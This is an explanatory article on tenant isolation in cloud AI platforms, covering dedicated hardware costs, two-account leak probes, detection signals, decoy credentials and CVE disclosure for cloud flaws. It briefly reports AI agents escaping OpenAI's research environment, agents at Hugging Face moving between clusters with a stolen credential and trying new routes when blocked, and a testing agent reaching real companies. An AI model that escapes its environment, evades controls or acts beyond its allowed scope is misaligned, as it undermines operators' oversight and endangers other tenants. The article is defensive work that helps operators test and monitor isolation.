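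*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) compares one developer's work over two 28-day periods, one using a commercial model and the other a model on the company's own GPUs. The company's own system cost 40.1% less than the commercial service when many users shared the GPUs, but 43.8% more when the GPUs were reserved for the developer. Reserving the GPUs therefore made the system 2.4 times as expensive as sharing them. These totals include the developer's time, so the difference in hardware cost alone is probably larger.

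One developer can hardly keep four powerful GPUs busy, so this is close to the worst case for idle hardware. A large customer whose jobs run day and night wastes little by having its own machines. Running a local model may also have a drawback unrelated to idle hardware. In the study, 74.9% of the developer's changes with the local model were repairs, compared with 45.9% with the commercial one. The work also changed during the study, so it can't show how much of that difference came from the model, but customers who insist on running everything themselves may have to accept a weaker model.

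Most of the other layers cost much less than dedicated hardware. Confidential computing slows inference by a few per cent when operators tune the software, and microVMs delay the start of a job by seconds or less. Monitoring adds more overhead. OpenAI estimates that its new system for watching models uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors.

Dedicated hardware removes the faults that come from sharing a machine, such as corrupted GPU memory, timing leaks and escapes to a host with other tenants on it. An operator can judge whether it is worth buying by comparing the extra cost with the reduction in expected losses. For example, if separate machines cost an extra $100,000 a year and lower the yearly chance of a breach through these faults from 1% to 0.2%, they pay for themselves only if a breach would cost more than $12.5 million.

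By that calculation, dedicated machines can easily be the better choice for a hospital group's records or an unreleased model. They are also the better choice for tests in which AI agents with their safeguards off attack software, because the agents are searching for the flaws that shared machines expose. For ordinary customers who only send questions to a model and run no code of their own, a shared machine with separate caches and tenant-limited credentials is probably enough.

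Dedicated machines give little protection against stolen credentials, because a credential for the management service works whichever machines that service manages. Hugging Face's intruders used a connector credential to move between clusters, so giving each customer a separate GPU wouldn't have stopped them. Customers who pay extra for dedicated hardware are still exposed if one account administers every customer's machines, since that account's credential can bypass the separation. An operator with a fixed budget should therefore split the administrative credentials and close indirect routes to the internet before buying more processors.

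## How can anyone tell whether isolation holds?

OpenAI had its own agents attack its redesigned research environment and learned that it still had ways out. An operator can start testing a tenant boundary more simply, by opening two accounts and trying to reach one from the other.

### Two accounts and a marked record

To test isolation, the operator uses two tenants it owns, A and B, and stores records in A that contain a long random string. The string appears nowhere else, so if B receives it, A's data has crossed the boundary. A tester logs in as B and tries to reach those records through every component the tenants share.

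AppSec Labs' *SaaS penetration testing*, a security company's description of its service, lists record identifiers, search, reports, exports and bulk requests among the routes to try. HelpMeTest's *Multi-Tenant Isolation Testing* adds caches, background jobs and administrative functions that skip the tenant filter. An AI platform has several more:

| Shared component | Attempt from tenant B | Sign of a leak |
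|---|---|---|
| Application interface | Ask for A's record by its identifier | The marked string |
| Document search | Ask a question that A's marked document answers best | A marked passage |
| Prompt cache | Send the beginning of A's marked prompt | Consistently faster replies, or a count of cached text above zero |
| Exports and background jobs | Request a report that would include A's records if unfiltered | The marked string in the file |
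| Logs and temporary files | Read everything B's account can display | The marked string |
| Internal network | Connect from B's workload to A's machines and internal services | Any accepted connection |

A refusal doesn't prove much by itself, because the request might have failed for another reason, such as a mistyped identifier. The tester also sends the same request with tenant A's credentials and confirms that it returns the record. Escape's *Tenant isolation concepts* describes a tool that automates this by replaying one user's requests with another's credentials and comparing the responses. The tester should also switch off the tenant check on a copy of the system and confirm that the probes then find leaks, as they did in Arceo and Narsing's search experiment.

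The operator has to repeat the tests after every change, including repairs. In 2023, Microsoft issued a fix for a cross-tenant Azure flaw reported by the security company Tenable, and four days later Tenable told Microsoft the fix was incomplete, according to CRN's *Critical Azure vulnerability another Microsoft security debacle*.

Two flaws reported in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for June 2026 suggest how thorough the list of routes has to be. One let logged-in users of Firebase Studio, a development tool, download other tenants' source code, and a two-account test would probably catch it. The other leaked other tenants' request logs through a private interface behind Google's web console, so testers who tried only the documented interfaces would have missed it. Testing internal interfaces does find such flaws. Techzine's *Cisco Secure Workload vulnerability can be exploited via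 API call* reports that Cisco itself found one that let an attacker without a login read and change settings across tenants.

### Starting from inside a shared component

A two-account test can pass even when one shared program holds a key to every tenant. The Hacker News' *Azure Cosmos DB Flaw Exposed Platform-Wide Key That Could Access Any Database* (2026) describes such a case, which Wiz found in Microsoft's Cosmos DB database service. Wiz's researchers queried their own database, broke out of the restricted environment that ran the query, and gained control of a gateway that handled many customers' queries. Credentials on the gateway led to a signing key that could retrieve the main access key of any Cosmos DB account. The gateway also enforced customers' network restrictions, so the researchers could have reached private accounts too.

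An operator can look for this weakness by giving testers control of one shared machine and having them list every credential they can collect there and everything those credentials open. This test measures the blast radius before anyone discovers a flaw that leads to the machine. Microsoft blocked the entry point within 48 hours of Wiz's report in November 2025, but did not eliminate the platform-wide key everywhere until July 2026.

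### What 300 clean probes prove

Suppose each probe has the same chance p of leaking, and the probes are independent. The chance that all n come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest leak rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If n probes find no leaks, the 95% upper limit on the leak rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean probes, the leak rate could be anywhere from zero to 1%, or up to 10,000 leaks in a million similar requests. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million clean probes.

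arc42's *Confidentiality by multitenance*, a sample requirement for software designers, asks for zero cross-tenant incidents in security testing. A team that sends ten probes can meet that standard more easily than one that sends a million, so the requirement should also state how many probes to send and which routes they must cover.

Real probes aren't independent, because software usually treats the same kind of request the same way each time. If 300 probes use only ten functions, the tester has evidence on only those ten. Even if all ten pass, up to 26% of comparable functions could lack the tenant check, at 95% confidence. Some leaks also appear only in conditions that a low-traffic test doesn't create, such as when a busy application reuses a database connection.

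The bound also assumes that future requests resemble the probes, but an attacker looks for the requests that get through. Suppose a platform accepts 1,000 kinds of request and one of them lacks a tenant check. Three hundred random probes would miss it 74% of the time. An attacker who finds it will send only that kind, and every request will leak data. The agents at Hugging Face also tried other routes when a control blocked them, so a long list of refused probes understates what a persistent attacker might do. The list also doesn't show how much a single success would expose.

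### Which events reveal an intruder with a valid login

Since tests will miss some routes, the operator also has to notice when somebody uses one. An intruder with a working credential may cause no failed logins, so the evidence lies in how they use it. Elastic, which sells security software, matched the Hugging Face intrusion to its own detection rules, several of which concern identity:

- a temporary token arrives from several network addresses
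- a long-lived key appears from a source that has never used it
- a program asks the control plane what it is allowed to do
- a service account lists secrets, or reads many in quick succession
- a program requests a token for a different service account

The tenant check in each service gives a more direct signal, since any mismatch that isn't an approved form of sharing deserves an alarm.

Rules about unusual behaviour produce false alarms. If a platform handles 10 million token uses a day and a rule wrongly flags one in 100,000, staff get 100 false alarms daily. Elastic recommends combining sources, such as by linking a credential read on a worker with later use of that credential in the cloud's audit log. It does not claim that its rules cover everything the agents tried. Somebody also has to act on the result, and in July 2026 Hugging Face's monitoring linked the signals but did not alert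 the on-call team.

Without logs, nobody can rule out past abuse, and customers were in that position after the Entra ID flaw of 2025. The two-account test can also check logging. After each probe, the tester looks for an entry that names the credential, the caller's tenant and the tenant that owns the data, and reports a missing entry as a fault even if the system refused the request. The logs need to be stored where a cluster administrator can't delete them, and the operator has to keep them long enough to investigate incidents discovered late. Anthropic found one of its incidents after about seven months, when an operator that deletes logs after 90 days would no longer have had the relevant entries.

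### Decoys and continuous attacks

A decoy credential is a key that no real program uses. The operator leaves it where an intruder would look, such as a secret store or a settings file, and sets an alarm to go off whenever anyone tries it. False alarms are rare because nobody has a legitimate reason to use the key, although the company's own secret scanners may set it off. If each place holds a different decoy, the operator can also tell which place the intruder has read.

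The monitoring company Datadog warned in November 2026 that automated attackers search for long-lived credentials first (Infosecurity Magazine, *Cloud Vulnerabilities Surge Fourfold in Less Than a Year*, 2026). A decoy that looks like such a key may therefore attract them early. A decoy among the 136 keys in Hugging Face's secret store could have given a clear warning if the agents had tried it. Decoys would probably not have caught Storm-0558, which forged its own tokens and had no need to try keys it found.

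Fixed probes cover only the routes somebody thought of. Continuous automated attack testing uses a program, now often an AI agent, that starts with an ordinary tenant's rights and keeps looking for other routes. It can change its approach when a control blocks it, as a real attacker would. The operator knows exactly when each attack began, so it can measure how long the alarm took to go off.

How often isolation is tested matters because systems change quickly. Datadog found that the median number of serious flaws in cloud workloads rose from four in May 2026 to 16 in November. These flaws were in outside software libraries, and many may be impossible to exploit, but a test from May would have provided little information about the libraries in use by November.

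An attack program may find nothing because it is bad at finding flaws. The operator can check by planting ten known flaws on a copy of the platform and counting how many the program finds. Open-ended attacks are also safer on the copy, since a testing agent reached real companies in Irregular's tests. The live system still needs the fixed two-account probes, because its settings may differ from the copy's.

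### What a customer can check

A customer can run the two-account test without the provider's help. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* lets customers attack their own systems on listed services without prior approval, and lets researchers interact with accounts they own or have written permission to use. Its promise not to take legal action doesn't cover unauthorised access to other customers' environments, and a researcher who comes across other people's data has to stop and report it immediately. Customers can therefore find a weak boundary, but they can't inspect the credentials on the provider's side.

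Customers rely partly on auditors to check the provider's side. AWS's *Vulnerability management* states that outside auditors validate the company's programme for handling flaws. Such an audit can show that a procedure exists and that staff followed it in the cases examined, but not that no flaw remains. Customers learn more from a report that specifies which services it covered, which cross-tenant routes the testers tried, and whether any test began inside a shared component.

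A contract can set how soon the provider must report a breach, how long it keeps logs and who pays for the damage. It can't prevent the breach, but early notice lets customers limit the harm. *Azure API Management vulnerability exploited to steal customers' secrets* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 attackers used a flaw in Azure API Management, a service that handles keys and traffic for companies' APIs, to steal credentials customers had stored there. *Azure Flaw Exploited to Target Secrets at Norwegian Energy Firms* (Kovacs, 2026) names Equinor and Skagerak Energi among the targets.

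According to Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Azure Flaw Exposed Customers' API Secrets*, Microsoft identified the problem on 18 November and fixed it the next day. It told affected customers in a private advisory that the fix did not invalidate credentials already taken. A customer who missed the advisory could have kept using keys that had been stolen. The flaw affected only instances that did not follow Microsoft's recommended security settings, so customers could have reduced the risk by using those settings.

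Customers had nothing to fix after the Cosmos DB flaw and little evidence to examine. Microsoft said its review found no unauthorised activity apart from the researchers' testing. It did not say how many customers could have been affected, according to the CNA news report *Cyber firm Wiz says flaw could have led to mass exposure*. Customers have to trust Microsoft's review, much as they did with the Entra ID flaw.

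### Why cloud flaws often had no number

Security teams track software flaws by their CVE numbers, but flaws in cloud services often had none. The CVE catalogue was developed mainly for software that customers install and have to update. An early version of its rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules*, included a test for whether a flaw existed only in an online service. A provider can fix such a service for everyone at once, so customers have no update to install.

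A 2019 rule change allowed CVE numbers for cloud flaws that customers or others had to help resolve. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that the company assigned numbers when it wanted customers or the industry to act. The rules barred outsiders from numbering flaws in a service they didn't own, according to Dark Reading's *Why some cloud services vulnerabilities are so hard to fix*, so they could not number the flaws Microsoft left out.

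Customers may want to know about a flaw even after the provider has fixed it, because they may need to replace credentials, search their logs or reconsider what they store with that provider. In March 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board urged providers to work with the CVE Program on prompt disclosure, and a rule change followed, according to Wiz's *Increasing transparency in cloud security*. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) acknowledged that providers had not disclosed flaws unless customers had to act, and promised CVE numbers for critical cloud flaws from then on. Google Cloud made a similar commitment that year, with a tag for flaws that need no customer action, SecurityWeek reported.

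The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), now in force, forbid organisations that assign CVE numbers from refusing one solely because the flaw is in a cloud service. They recommend but do not require disclosure of any flaw that could cause significant harm. The supplier normally gets the first chance to decide whether to assign a number. If a flaw is already public and the supplier declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide whether the flaw is real.

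Practice still varies between providers:

| Provider | Flaws that get a number when the provider can fix them alone |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Critical ones, under its 2024 promise |
| Google Cloud | Critical ones, under its 2024 promise, and in 2026 also several rated high |
| AWS | Those scoring at least 4.0 out of 10, if customers need to assess the impact or the flaw may become public |

Under AWS's policy, a flaw that the company finds and fixes itself may never get a CVE number if customers have nothing to assess and outsiders are unlikely to hear of it. Google Cloud's bulletins include a logging flaw that could have sent a customer's logs to someone else's storage. Google rated it medium severity and listed no CVE number.

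A provider can also dispute that a flaw exists. In March 2026 the researcher Justin O'Leary reported that a user with only a backup role could become administrator of a Kubernetes cluster on Azure. According to Sharma (2026) in *Microsoft rejects critical Azure vulnerability report, no CVE issued*, the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and suppliers handle such reports, confirmed the flaw. Microsoft called the behaviour expected and recommended against assigning a CVE number, and the center closed the case because the rules left the decision to Microsoft. O'Leary later found that the attack no longer worked, though Microsoft said it had made no product changes. This flaw was inside one customer's environment, but the same procedure would apply to a flaw between customers.

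### Should disclosure be compulsory?

The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (2026), a policy brief by Sara Ann Brackett, argues that voluntary disclosure isn't enough. Providers judge the severity of their own flaws, and the 2024 promises cover only critical ones, so the public data is distorted. A flaw without a CVE number also can't enter the US government's catalogue of known exploited flaws, which limits officials' ability to warn others. Cloud flaws that have numbers can be included. Security Point Break (2026) reported that a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Power Pages website service appeared in the catalogue after attackers used it.

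Brackett wants policy to "incentivize and mandate" transparency. She suggests adding cloud-specific reporting duties to two measures that were still unfinished in March 2026, the US rule on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure and the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. She would also bring back the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government dissolved in early 2025, and give it power to compel evidence. The brief does not specify which flaws providers would have to report, or how soon.

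The providers' published policies describe voluntary commitments and take no position on whether these should be legal duties. Microsoft wrote in 2024 that openness helps the industry learn, but that some customers don't want to spend time on flaws they can do nothing about, so it added a filter to its list of flaws. AWS says its bulletins balance transparency with protecting customers' data, and it asks researchers not to publish a flaw before AWS has fixed it. Google Cloud has published flaws that its own team found and fixed in Vertex AI.

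Voluntary disclosure has clearly improved since 2022, but gaps remain where providers have the most reason to stay silent. A narrow duty to disclose could cover any flaw that let one tenant reach another, and apply only after the flaw is fixed. Customers would get few irrelevant notices, and attackers would learn little they could use. A useful notice would state when customers were exposed and whether the provider's logs could have revealed abuse.

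Delivering such notices is harder than requiring them. *Former ONCD official Knake offers proposals for cloud providers* (Beard, 2025) reports that Rob Knake, a former deputy US national cyber director, saw merit in a shared system for notifying cloud customers but found significant technical and governance obstacles. A reporting duty also wouldn't settle disputes like O'Leary's, in which the provider denies any flaw exists, unless someone else can examine the evidence and decide.
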